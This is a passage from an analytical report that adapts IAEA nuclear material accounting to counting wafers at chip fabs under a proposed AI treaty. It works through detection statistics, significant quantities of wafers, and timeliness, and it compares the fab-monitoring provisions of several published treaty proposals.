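With a σ(MUF) of 36 kg, a difference of 20 kg at the end of the year is unremarkable. The inspector has to choose a value of MUF above which to investigate. If MUF follows a normal distribution and the threshold is 1.645σ, or 59 kg, a plant that has diverted nothing will cause a false alarm in 5% of its balances.

If uranium really is missing, MUF will vary around the size of the loss instead of around zero. For MUF to exceed the 59 kg threshold in 95% of cases, the loss has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. The smallest loss the inspector can reliably detect is therefore about 3.29σ, or 118 kg of uranium-235.

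The IAEA compares losses with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. For low-enriched uranium, this is 75 kg of uranium-235. At this plant, 75 kg is 0.625% of a year's throughput, and the balance could easily miss it:

| False-alarm rate | Investigate above | Loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a 75 kg loss |
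|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 kg | 118 kg | 67% |
| 1% | 84 kg | 143 kg | 40% |

The IAEA gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, so the second row is closer to its practice. The plant could detect a 75 kg loss 95% of the time with 5% false alarms only if it processed no more than about 190 tonnes a year or measured more accurately.

The problem is worse at large plants that handle plutonium. A plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with the expected error of 1%, would have a σ(MUF) of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium.

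Sandia National Laboratories reports that the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech found no benefit from taking stock more often when a loss is spread over the whole year, even though each balance then covers less uranium and has a smaller error. Suppose someone removes 118 kg in twelve equal monthly amounts of about 10 kg. If the measurement errors are independent and we ignore errors in the stock-takes, each month's σ is 36/√12, or 10.4 kg. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, the inspector must set each month's threshold at about 27 kg. The chance that at least one month will exceed it is 43%, compared with 95% for a single yearly balance. Monthly balances are still useful for finding a sudden loss or narrowing down when a loss occurred.

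Besides the balance, nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and measurements of individual containers, so the chance of detecting a loss is higher than these figures suggest. Low-enriched uranium also can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, which gives inspectors more time.

### Why wafers are easier to count

A fab has no direct equivalent of the error at a fuel plant that can measure its uranium only to within 0.3%. The model fab starts 600,000 wafers a year. If its account had a standard error of 0.3%, σ would be 1,800 wafers, and an inspector could reliably detect only losses above about 5,900. That is about 18 times the 323 wafers needed to fill the hidden data center.

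The wafers in a carrier can be counted exactly. Under both the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* and the NRC's rule, an account of countable items should close at zero. The IAEA applies its statistical test of material unaccounted for only to areas that handle bulk material. Even one missing wafer would therefore need an explanation.

Because each wafer has a code, an inspector who finds one missing knows which wafer it is, its last recorded step and the machine that processed it, whereas a uranium balance doesn't show which drum a missing 5 kg of powder came from. A surplus wafer can't cancel out a missing one, because their codes differ. Frequent stock-takes can weaken a test for slow uranium losses, but they don't weaken a wafer account, because it has no measurement error that could mask a small loss. Extra counts take time but give the operator fewer chances to move wafers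 in and out unseen.

Real accounts would still contain mistakes. If the model fab made one clerical error for every 10,000 wafers started, an inspector would have about 60 a year to resolve. Most should have an ordinary cause, such as a mistyped entry or a wafer in the wrong slot. The treaty would need a deadline for resolving them, because otherwise an operator could hide diverted wafers by leaving a few discrepancies open every month.

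The IAEA classes material as an item only if it is individually identified. Fuel pellets can be counted, but they are bulk material if the plant doesn't identify each one. A sealed, numbered rod is an item, so the fuel plant turns bulk material into items as it works. A chip maker turns items into bulk material if it cuts numbered wafers into dies and keeps them in trays without recording which is which. A wafer account keeps its advantage after cutting only if every die remains traceable.

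A fab also fails half of the IAEA's definition of an "item facility". At such a facility, such as most reactors, all the material is in item form and each item remains intact and unaltered while there. The model fab's wafers keep their codes for 90 days, but the fab's purpose is to alter the wafers, so an inspector who finds the right one still has to check what is on it.

### Cheap blanks and valuable processing

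A blank 300 mm wafer costs very roughly $100, while a finished 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000, according to the market estimate given earlier. The blanks for the hidden data center would therefore cost roughly $32,000. An operator could get them in many ways, including buying them before the treaty begins, so controlling blanks as strictly as enriched uranium would achieve little.

Nuclear safeguards deal with cheap raw material by applying full accounting only once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The IAEA does not apply its accounting procedures to uranium in mines or ore-processing plants. Before uranium reaches the required purity, states still have to report certain imports and exports.

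A wafer account could likewise start at the first patterned layer, when a machine first prints part of a circuit. The supplier would report deliveries of blank wafers, but the inspector would not have to track each one after delivery. At the model fab, this would keep most of the 30,000 test wafers per quarter out of the main account, since few of them receive a circuit. If printing began two days after release, about 3,300 released wafers would be waiting outside the account at any time. Starting the account at printing would also settle when a wafer counts as started, because the machine records when it prints the first layer.

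Because the accounting starts later, a wafer that the operator never declared would have no earlier record, so the inspector could not detect it by comparing blanks received with wafers released. The inspector would have to rely on the printing machines' logs instead, and the operator must not be able to edit them. The supplier's reports would still be worth keeping as a second check.

In one respect a fab is more like a reactor than a fuel plant, because the value of a wafer comes mostly from processing. A fuel plant handles dangerous material that someone might steal, whereas a reactor operator can turn harmless material into something useful for weapons. The IAEA calls undeclared production in a declared plant "misuse". Its example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a reactor and removes them once some of the uranium has become plutonium. Processing undeclared blank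 wafers in a fab would be very similar, and the books could be accurate about all the declared material without revealing it.

Inspectors therefore need an account of the work the machines do. Suppose the model fab's products have 80 mask layers each, and its printing machines normally make four million passes per month, each exposing a whole wafer. The histories of the declared wafers should together account for every pass. If the operator secretly ran 323 extra wafers through all 80 layers, the machines would make 25,840 passes that belong to no declared wafer.

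The hidden wafers' passes are a small share of the total, 0.65% if they all happen in one month and 0.05% if the operator spreads them over a year. If 1% of layers had to be printed again because of mistakes, rework alone would add 40,000 passes a month, so an inspector with only the monthly total could not find the hidden wafers. With a log that gives the wafer code for each pass, the inspector could subtract the declared production and rework and examine what remains. This would apply item accounting to the processing as well as to the wafers.

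Unfinished wafers are easier to safeguard against theft than most nuclear material, because a thief would need a second fab with the same process to complete them, and few exist. The inspector can therefore worry less about theft in the middle of the line and concentrate on the last steps, the store of finished wafers, and the exits. However, a secret product that stays on the line until it is complete remains a concern at every step.

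### Equal counts, different products

If the model fab declares that it started 10,000 AI wafers and 40,000 phone wafers in a month, but 323 of the wafers it declared as phone wafers are really AI wafers, the balance is still zero.

Weight alone would mislead a nuclear inspector in the same way, since a kilogram of uranium could be reactor fuel or nearly pure uranium-235. The IAEA therefore has states report both the total weight of uranium in each enriched batch and the weight of its fissile isotopes. It also has codes for recording when a plant changes uranium's category, for example by blending natural and enriched uranium.

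A wafer account could follow this model by recording the number of wafers and their design, with a separate entry whenever the fab changes a lot's product. In the example, the declared figures would still be false, but the inspector could test the specific claim that these 323 wafers carry a phone processor.

A fab's claim about its wafers is harder to test than a fuel plant's claim about its uranium. Instruments can measure enrichment from the radiation a sample emits, often without opening its container, and the result is a single percentage. Wafers have no equivalent measurement. The closest is the transistor estimate in the US foundry rule, but a large chip for a network switch or a personal computer may also have tens of billions of transistors, so the estimate doesn't prove that a die is an AI chip.

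An inspector may need only a yes-or-no answer, not a percentage. The IAEA distinguishes a variables test, which measures a quantity such as weight, from an attributes test, which checks a yes-or-no property such as whether a seal is intact. Checking a wafer against a registered design is an attributes test. The fab would give the inspector a reference image of each design, perhaps kept in a sealed computer on site, and the inspector would use a microscope to compare small areas of the sampled wafers with it. The inspector should choose the areas at random after the operator has presented the wafer.

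This moves much of the difficulty from checking wafers to checking the register. If an operator registers an AI chip as a "video processor", every wafer will still match its reference image. Specialists would have to examine each design once and decide whether the treaty covers it. That is a large task because foundries serve many customers who guard their layouts, but there are far fewer designs than wafers. The specialists could start with dies above a certain size, because small phone chips would make poor substitutes for AI accelerators.

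A reference image also has to cover the right layers. A wafer halfway through production may not yet have the features that distinguish two related products. The inspector could record the wafer's code and examine the same wafer again near the end of the line. If the operator changed the product in between, the change should appear in the account.

### From the wafer to the die

Even if every wafer carries the right design, an operator could hide chips by understating die yield. Nuclear accounting has a milder version of this problem. Inspectors need to track uranium-235, but the plant handles cylinders and drums, so every entry involves a conversion. An inspector can check that conversion by sending a sample of uranium to an independent laboratory. To check die yield, the inspector would have to repeat the electrical tests or watch the fab perform them.

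One solution is to assume that every die works until the operator shows otherwise. Each wafer with the 814 mm² die would then count as 63 chips. Suppose the treaty allowed the model fab a million AI chips a year. If all candidate dies counted, the fab would reach its limit after about 15,900 wafers, although only about 492,000 of the chips would work. If the operator could hand over failed dies for destruction and have them subtracted from the total, the fab could make about 32,300 wafers.

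This rule removes the incentive to understate the yield. Every die the operator claims as a failure has to be physically present, and the operator loses any good die it claims as a failure. Similarly, IAEA safeguards on uranium can end when the agency determines that the material has been consumed or has become practicably irrecoverable.

Chip companies often switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest as a slower product. Such a die should count as a chip, perhaps with a lower weight. The inspector should also make sure that dies awaiting destruction stay in the building, so that another company can't salvage them.

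The packaging plant would have to continue the accounting after wafers leave the fab. The IAEA compares what the shipper of a batch reports sending with what the receiver measures, and tests whether measurement error could explain the difference. A small difference is normal for uranium, but there should be none for wafers or individually identified dies. Even this comparison would track chips only as far as the declared customer, which was itself the problem in the Sophgo case.

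### How many wafers would matter

No agreement defines a significant quantity of wafers. Without one, an inspector can't say how many carriers to check.

A treaty could derive a figure from the number of chips it considers dangerous. Let T be that threshold, stated in H100-equivalents, n the number of candidate dies per wafer, y the die yield and c the performance of each chip relative to an H100. Then

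significant quantity = T / (n × y × c)

If the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents and the chips perform like an H100, the result for the 814 mm² die depends only on the yield. The table also gives results for a lower and a higher threshold, rounded up to whole wafers:

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | 31 working dies per wafer | 50 working dies | All 63 working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 wafers | 20 | 16 |
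| 10,000 | 323 wafers | 200 | 159 |
| 100,000 | 3,226 wafers | 2,000 | 1,588 |

These thresholds are only illustrative. It would be safer for a treaty to assume that every die works, because yields improve over time and an operator may conceal them. That assumption gives 159 wafers for the middle threshold, or about six lots. Following the IAEA's approach would instead mean using a realistic yield, because the IAEA sets its significant quantities higher than the material in the finished weapon to allow for unavoidable manufacturing losses.

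The cautious choice makes inspections slower. If six lots were missing instead of 13, inspectors would have to check about 2,320 carriers instead of 1,215 for a 95% chance of detection.

The lower figure also leaves less room for every other error. At the middle threshold and the mature yield, a significant quantity is 0.054% of the fab's yearly wafer starts. At the fuel plant, 75 kg was 0.625% of yearly throughput, more than ten times as large a share, so the fab's account would have to be correspondingly more exact. If the treaty set its threshold at 100,000 H100-equivalents instead, the two shares would be about the same.

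A single threshold counted in wafers would not suit every chip design. For some purposes, the IAEA uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives highly enriched uranium more weight than low-enriched uranium. A treaty could similarly weight each wafer by the computing power of the chips it could yield. Suppose a fab is missing 100 wafers of H100-class dies and 50 wafers of a chip the same size but twice as fast. If all the dies worked, each batch would account for 6,300 H100-equivalents, for a total loss of 12,600. That exceeds the threshold of 10,000, even though only 150 wafers are missing and it would take 159 wafers of H100-class dies to reach the threshold.

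The analogy's deeper weakness is that computing power has no natural threshold. The IAEA's figures are approximate, but they have a physical basis, because too little plutonium won't explode at all. A data center with 9,000 chips is almost as useful as one with 10,000. Better chips and more efficient software would also let a developer do the same work with fewer wafers. If each chip's performance doubled, the significant quantity would fall from 159 wafers to 80.

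A treaty could set the threshold for a fixed period and require a technical body to review it, for example every year. The number would still be a political choice. Inspectors would use it to decide how much effort to make, and states should not treat it as an amount they may safely lose. Small diversions could also add up over several years, since chips remain usable after an accounting period closes. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total of unresolved differences across quarters.

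### How soon an inspector would have to know

Finding a missing significant quantity after someone has already used it is of limited value. The IAEA therefore plans its inspections around conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
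| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals follow roughly the same order: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for those in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

For wafers, the equivalent is the time until the chips are running in a data center, which depends on how far production has gone. An illustrative figure for cutting, packaging and installation is 60 days, though a shortage of memory or packaging capacity could make it much longer.

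| What the operator diverts | Time left on the line | Time until the chips run |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | 90 days | 150 days |
| Wafer halfway through the line | 45 days | 105 days |
| Blank wafer in an urgent lot | 15 days | 75 days |
| Finished wafer | None | 60 days |

By this measure, an ordinary blank wafer is comparable to low-enriched uranium, while a finished wafer is closer to spent fuel. A yearly stock-take may be adequate for a fuel plant but would be far too infrequent for a fab, because the model fab replaces its entire stock of unfinished wafers four times a year.

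A quarterly count fits the 90-day cycle better, but it leaves little time to react. If the operator removed finished wafers the day after a count, the chips could be running a month before the next count. Inspectors could count the finished store every month and the whole line every quarter, since the store holds only 460 carriers, compared with 5,910 on the line. If wafers disappeared just after a visit, even a monthly count would leave at most 30 days to investigate the discrepancy.

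Urgent lots can pass through the whole line between two counts, so they need a different approach. The standard one-week notice for a routine inspection at a low-enriched uranium plant would also be too long, since it is nearly half of a 15-day production run. Short-notice visits and hourly declarations would partly address both problems.

A fab has better records for this purpose than a fuel plant. Some nuclear plants practise near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed, continually updated records and makes them available to the IAEA. When the operator can't measure the material inside a piece of equipment, it has to estimate the quantity and state the uncertainty. A fab's manufacturing execution system (MES) needs no such estimates, so an inspector could calculate the book inventory every hour, though the physical count would still take days.

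How much delay in detection would be acceptable depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Chips still exist after a data center starts using them, so a government that learned of the diversion later could still demand their removal, if someone could find them. If the aim is to stop a particular training run, the inspector has to detect the diversion before that run ends.

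## What AI treaty proposals ask of chip fabs

Most published proposals for AI treaties would start tracking chips at the fab, but none of the main ones sets out a wafer balance. They rely on counts of finished chips or chip-making machines and leave wafer accounting to later work.

### Why a treaty needs a figure from the fab

Shavit proposed that inspectors find out what AI chips have been used for by examining a random sample, drawn from a directory of all such chips and their owners. Inspectors could not pick a chip that was missing from the directory, so they would need to know how many chips the fabs had made. If the fabs had made a million chips and the directory listed 990,000, inspectors would know to look for the missing 10,000.

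This is why Shavit wanted to know the world's total output. He was optimistic about counting it partly because key machines could be recorded on continuous video, as in nuclear fuel production, but he did not explain how to get a chip count from the video. Even with an exact wafer count, a small error in die yield would matter. If the model fab made only the 814 mm² die, it would finish about 1.5 million working chips a month. If the average yield were 31.2 working dies per wafer instead of 31, that total would rise by 9,700, almost enough to fill the hidden data center.

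Baker described a hypothetical agreement under which states would report every advanced AI chip, and every machine that makes them, to an international organisation. The reports would include locations and unique identifiers. Baker did not propose a separate account for wafers. He described the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work, and said it was not a policy suggestion.

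Even a perfect count of new production would miss the chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of treaty proposals, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At 31 chips per wafer, a million chips would come from about 32,300 wafers, less than three weeks of starts at the model fab.

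A government that wanted 10,000 hidden chips might therefore start with old ones instead of getting new ones from fabs. But AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so new production would matter more the longer a treaty stayed in force.

### The production rules in the draft treaty

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on production. It applies to plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips", so it could cover a fab that makes only phone processors but whose process could also make AI chips. Monitoring would continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were installed in a declared data center. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

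A plant would have to stop making AI chips for as long as the technical body could not track its production, even if inspectors had no proof that anyone had diverted a wafer. The owner would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. At the market estimate of $20,000 per wafer, a halt would cost the model fab about $970 million a month in sales if it made only AI wafers.

However, the halt would apply only to AI chips. The fab could keep making phone chips on the same machines, so an inspector would still have to check that none of the "phone" wafers carried AI chips. Closing the whole fab would remove this problem, but it would also cut off all the fab's other customers.

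Article VI allows a yearly limit on chip production. The limit should leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but keep a country from stockpiling enough chips to build superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty. To apply the limit, inspectors would need to know which chips count toward it.

The draft's commentary is inconsistent about whether AI chips are easy to identify. Scher and colleagues say in their notes on production that AI chips are easy to tell apart from the other chips a fab makes, but in their notes on definitions they say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For data centers, they avoid the problem by limiting total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. A production limit could work the same way, by multiplying the number of dies of each design by that design's performance. Nobody would then have to decide whether a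 powerful graphics chip was an "AI chip", but the fab would need a separate account for each powerful design, and independent experts would have to check its stated performance.

Article V would also help account for die yield if the parties extended it to fabs. Under it, a broken or defective AI chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for dies that fail their tests. The article was written for chips in or on their way to declared data centers, so the parties would have to add dies explicitly.

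Article V also requires states to update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. That interval would be too long for fabs, because an urgent lot might start and leave the fab between two reports.

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan, where it is based, might not be able to join the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might give inspectors access to TSMC's fabs. TSMC would probably worry about where its records went, because China would help run the organisation that received them. The company has already left SICAS to avoid disclosing much less detailed figures.

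### What "highly feasible" means

Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would check that a fab's capacity was as claimed and that it was not making or distributing chips without authorisation. They would visit fabs, use cameras and interview employees. According to a short note, the work also "includes inventory audits".

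A high rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. Their time estimate covers designing and introducing the measure. For this estimate, they assume worldwide political will comparable to that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

The rating seems reasonable for counting wafers. Inspectors could use sorters, random samples and lists from the fab's manufacturing execution system (MES), all of which already exist. But the rating does not measure how likely an audit is to find 13 missing lots, or how well an audit would work against falsified records. Both matter because Scher and Thiergart expect some states to spend billions of dollars on evading verification.

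They are less confident about tracking raw materials and components, which they rate as moderately feasible and expect to take one to three years. They are unsure whether these materials are specific enough to AI for tracking to be worthwhile. Blank wafers certainly aren't specific enough, since phone chips are made from the same wafers.

Scher and Thiergart propose another measure that could help inspectors identify products. If a treaty required security features on AI chips, international experts would examine the designs and test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that they matched. Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict rules to protect the designs. These experts could also decide which designs the treaty covers and approve the reference images for inspecting wafers.

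The experts would need different criteria from those Scher and Thiergart use to define AI chips. Scher and Thiergart's criteria come from US export controls and include performance, performance density and whether a company markets the chip for data centers. An expert can estimate performance from a design, but can't tell how a company will market the chips by examining a wafer.

### Eight proposals compared

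Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight proposals. Two are the works by Scher and Thiergart and by Scher and colleagues. The lead authors of the others are Al Ramiah, Miotti, Aguirre, Wasil, Harack and Baker, whose entry is a 2025 paper with several co-authors, not the report of 2023. The comparison finds production tracking in six proposals and fab inspections in three:

| Tracks chip production | Inspects fabs | Proposals |
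|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Yes | No | Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues; Aguirre; Baker and colleagues (2025) |
| No | Yes | Wasil and colleagues |
| No | No | Miotti and colleagues |

A wafer account needs both tracking, which supplies the records, and inspection, which supplies an independent count. By this comparison, only two of the eight proposals have both. The three proposals that include fab inspections are all studies of verification methods. Four proposals set limits on computing power, which brings them closest to a complete agreement, but none of the four includes fab inspections.

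Koopmanschap and Barten's classification is open to argument. The draft treaty arguably belongs in the top row, because Article VI provides for monitoring at production plants and its commentary cites the inspection of missile factories as a precedent. They may have left it out because the draft specifies no monitoring methods. They also don't credit Scher and Thiergart with proposing export controls on chip-making equipment, which Scher and Thiergart recommend to reduce the number of countries that inspectors must cover.

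In the comparison, a proposal also counts as tracking production if it includes any measure for doing so. A proposal that registers chips after packaging would therefore be classified the same way as one that follows every wafer.

### The wafer records each proposal would need

None of these proposals lists the wafer records that inspectors would use, but we can infer them from what each one is supposed to achieve:

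| Proposal | Wafer records needed | Who would hold them | How it deals with dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Wafers leaving each fab; later transfers of wafers and dies | Each company in the chain; an international consortium would keep the chip directory | Video of key machines; the last holder is responsible for missing items |
| Baker | Wafers processed by each machine; materials bought; wafers leaving | The fab, with separate readings for inspectors | Assumes that a fab may under-report and measures its output independently |
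| Scher and Thiergart | Stock lists for audits; transfer records | The fab and later holders; a central verifier would list the plants | Assumes a well-funded state may cheat; uses inspectors, cameras and interviews |
| Scher and colleagues | At least the output of each design | Probably the fab and the technical body | Assumes little trust between states, but leaves the methods to an annex |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Records that follow each chip from fabrication onward | Not specified | Assumes that countries enforce the rules successfully |

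The assumption in the last row is the most serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a government helped a fab keep a second set of books, its regulators would report no violations.

Baker's proposal depends least on the operator's word, and his methods would also be useful alongside a wafer balance.

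### Instruments, purchases and exits

The three measures that Baker suggests against under-reporting would help with different kinds of false records:

| False record | Wafer balance | Instruments on printing machines | Purchases of blanks | Exit monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started but not recorded | Only if they are present at a count | Yes, if they read wafer codes | Sometimes | Yes, if inspectors find the wafers |
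| Good wafers recorded as scrap | No | No | No | Yes, if inspectors check the scrap |
| AI wafers recorded as phone wafers | No | Only if they also identify the mask | No | Only if inspectors examine the pattern |
| Finished wafers removed without a record | Yes | No | No | Yes, if inspectors find the wafers |

Baker would also allow instruments on the power supply instead of the machines. Measuring electricity would be less intrusive but too crude. Even if the operator made all 323 hidden wafers in one month and power use rose in proportion, the increase would be about 0.65%, which an ordinary change in products or maintenance could hide.

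Instruments that read wafer codes would be more useful, but the operator could send hidden wafers to a printing machine without one. Inspectors would therefore have to equip every machine that could print a given essential layer, for at least one such layer. In a fab that uses extreme ultraviolet machines for its finest layers, they could equip only those machines, because every hidden wafer would have to pass through one.

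Exit monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle. A lot of 25 wafers weighs about 3.2 kg, and the 323 hidden wafers weigh about 41 kg, so one person could carry them out in a few trips. Inspectors would have to check bags, parcels, waste and machine parts as well as trucks.

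The exit is still a good place to count declared wafers. The model fab finishes about 1,617 wafers a day, or 65 carriers. At ten minutes per carrier, one sorter could read all their codes in about 11 hours, which is far less work than reading every wafer on the line. A permanent team at the exit could check every finished wafer, while a visiting team would normally have to sample.

The exit team could also look for AI wafers that the fab had recorded as phone wafers. If 323 of a year's finished wafers were disguised this way, examining about 15 random wafers a day under a microscope would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be about the same if the operator shipped all 323 in one month. Both estimates assume that the inspectors would recognise the AI chip. Many of the other disguised wafers might already have left by the time the inspectors found one, but the inspectors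 would know which records to investigate.

Baker suggests requiring data centers and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum time before shipping them, so inspectors have a chance to see them. The same rule could apply to a fab's finished wafers. A seven-day minimum would hardly slow the model fab down, because its store holds about a week's output and Lot L200 already waited seven days between the end of the production line and shipment.

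Baker also suggests storing unwanted chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction. A fab could store its scrapped wafers the same way, but if they took five years to become obsolete, the model fab would accumulate 90,000 of them, enough to fill 3,600 carriers. Crushing them in front of an inspector would probably be cheaper.

### Does it help that there are so few fabs?

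Koopmanschap and Barten think that chip tracking, combined with controls on transfers and fabs, is technically sufficient to keep new chips under control. They base this on the small number of companies involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet machines.

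The number of inspections looks manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Inspecting each of two dozen fabs 12 times a year would take 288 visits. Catching urgent lots might require 72 visits to each fab, or 1,728 a year. At that rate, covering all 48 fabs in the OECD's count would take 3,456 visits, more than the IAEA's annual total.

But concentration also makes accounting harder. If TSMC both makes and packages the wafers, the packaging plant's receipts are no longer an outside check on the fab's shipments, so inspectors would have to check that plant themselves.

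Memory would be a better outside check. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so 10,000 of them need 800,000 GB. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring memory production as well as logic fabs. Inspectors could compare the memory delivered with the number of AI chips assembled, and a surplus of memory would suggest undeclared chips. But the memory makers would also need reliable accounts, and a government with a domestic memory maker could falsify both sets of accounts.

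The hardest problem for a treaty may be a low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking does not fundamentally break down as the amount of computing power that matters gets smaller, because every chip remains under observation from fabrication onward. That is true if the tracking is complete. If inspectors rely on samples from the line, their work increases quickly:

| Size of hidden site in H100-equivalents | Wafers needed | Lots missing | Carriers to check for 95% detection |
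|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 323 | 13 | 1,215 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 2 | About 4,590 |
| 17 | 1 | Part of one | 5,615 |

The last row follows from the draft treaty, which requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. One wafer with 31 working dies has enough chips to exceed that limit. Inspectors would have to check 95% of the model fab's carriers to have a 95% chance of finding the one with the missing wafer.

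Inspectors could not count on finding a data center after its chips had left the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them, though they warn that this figure comes from a single analysis. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. A treaty that aimed to control clusters this small would need inspectors to read every wafer as it leaves the fab.

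It would also need very tight rules for prototypes, but none of the five proposals examined here in detail has a rule for engineering lots.

Fab owners might object to these measures long before inspectors reached the technical limits of verification, because permanent exit teams and design reviews would expose information that chip makers guard closely. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and might expose sensitive information. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors can work without learning much about the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but he is unsure whether AI inspections could protect trade secrets equally well.
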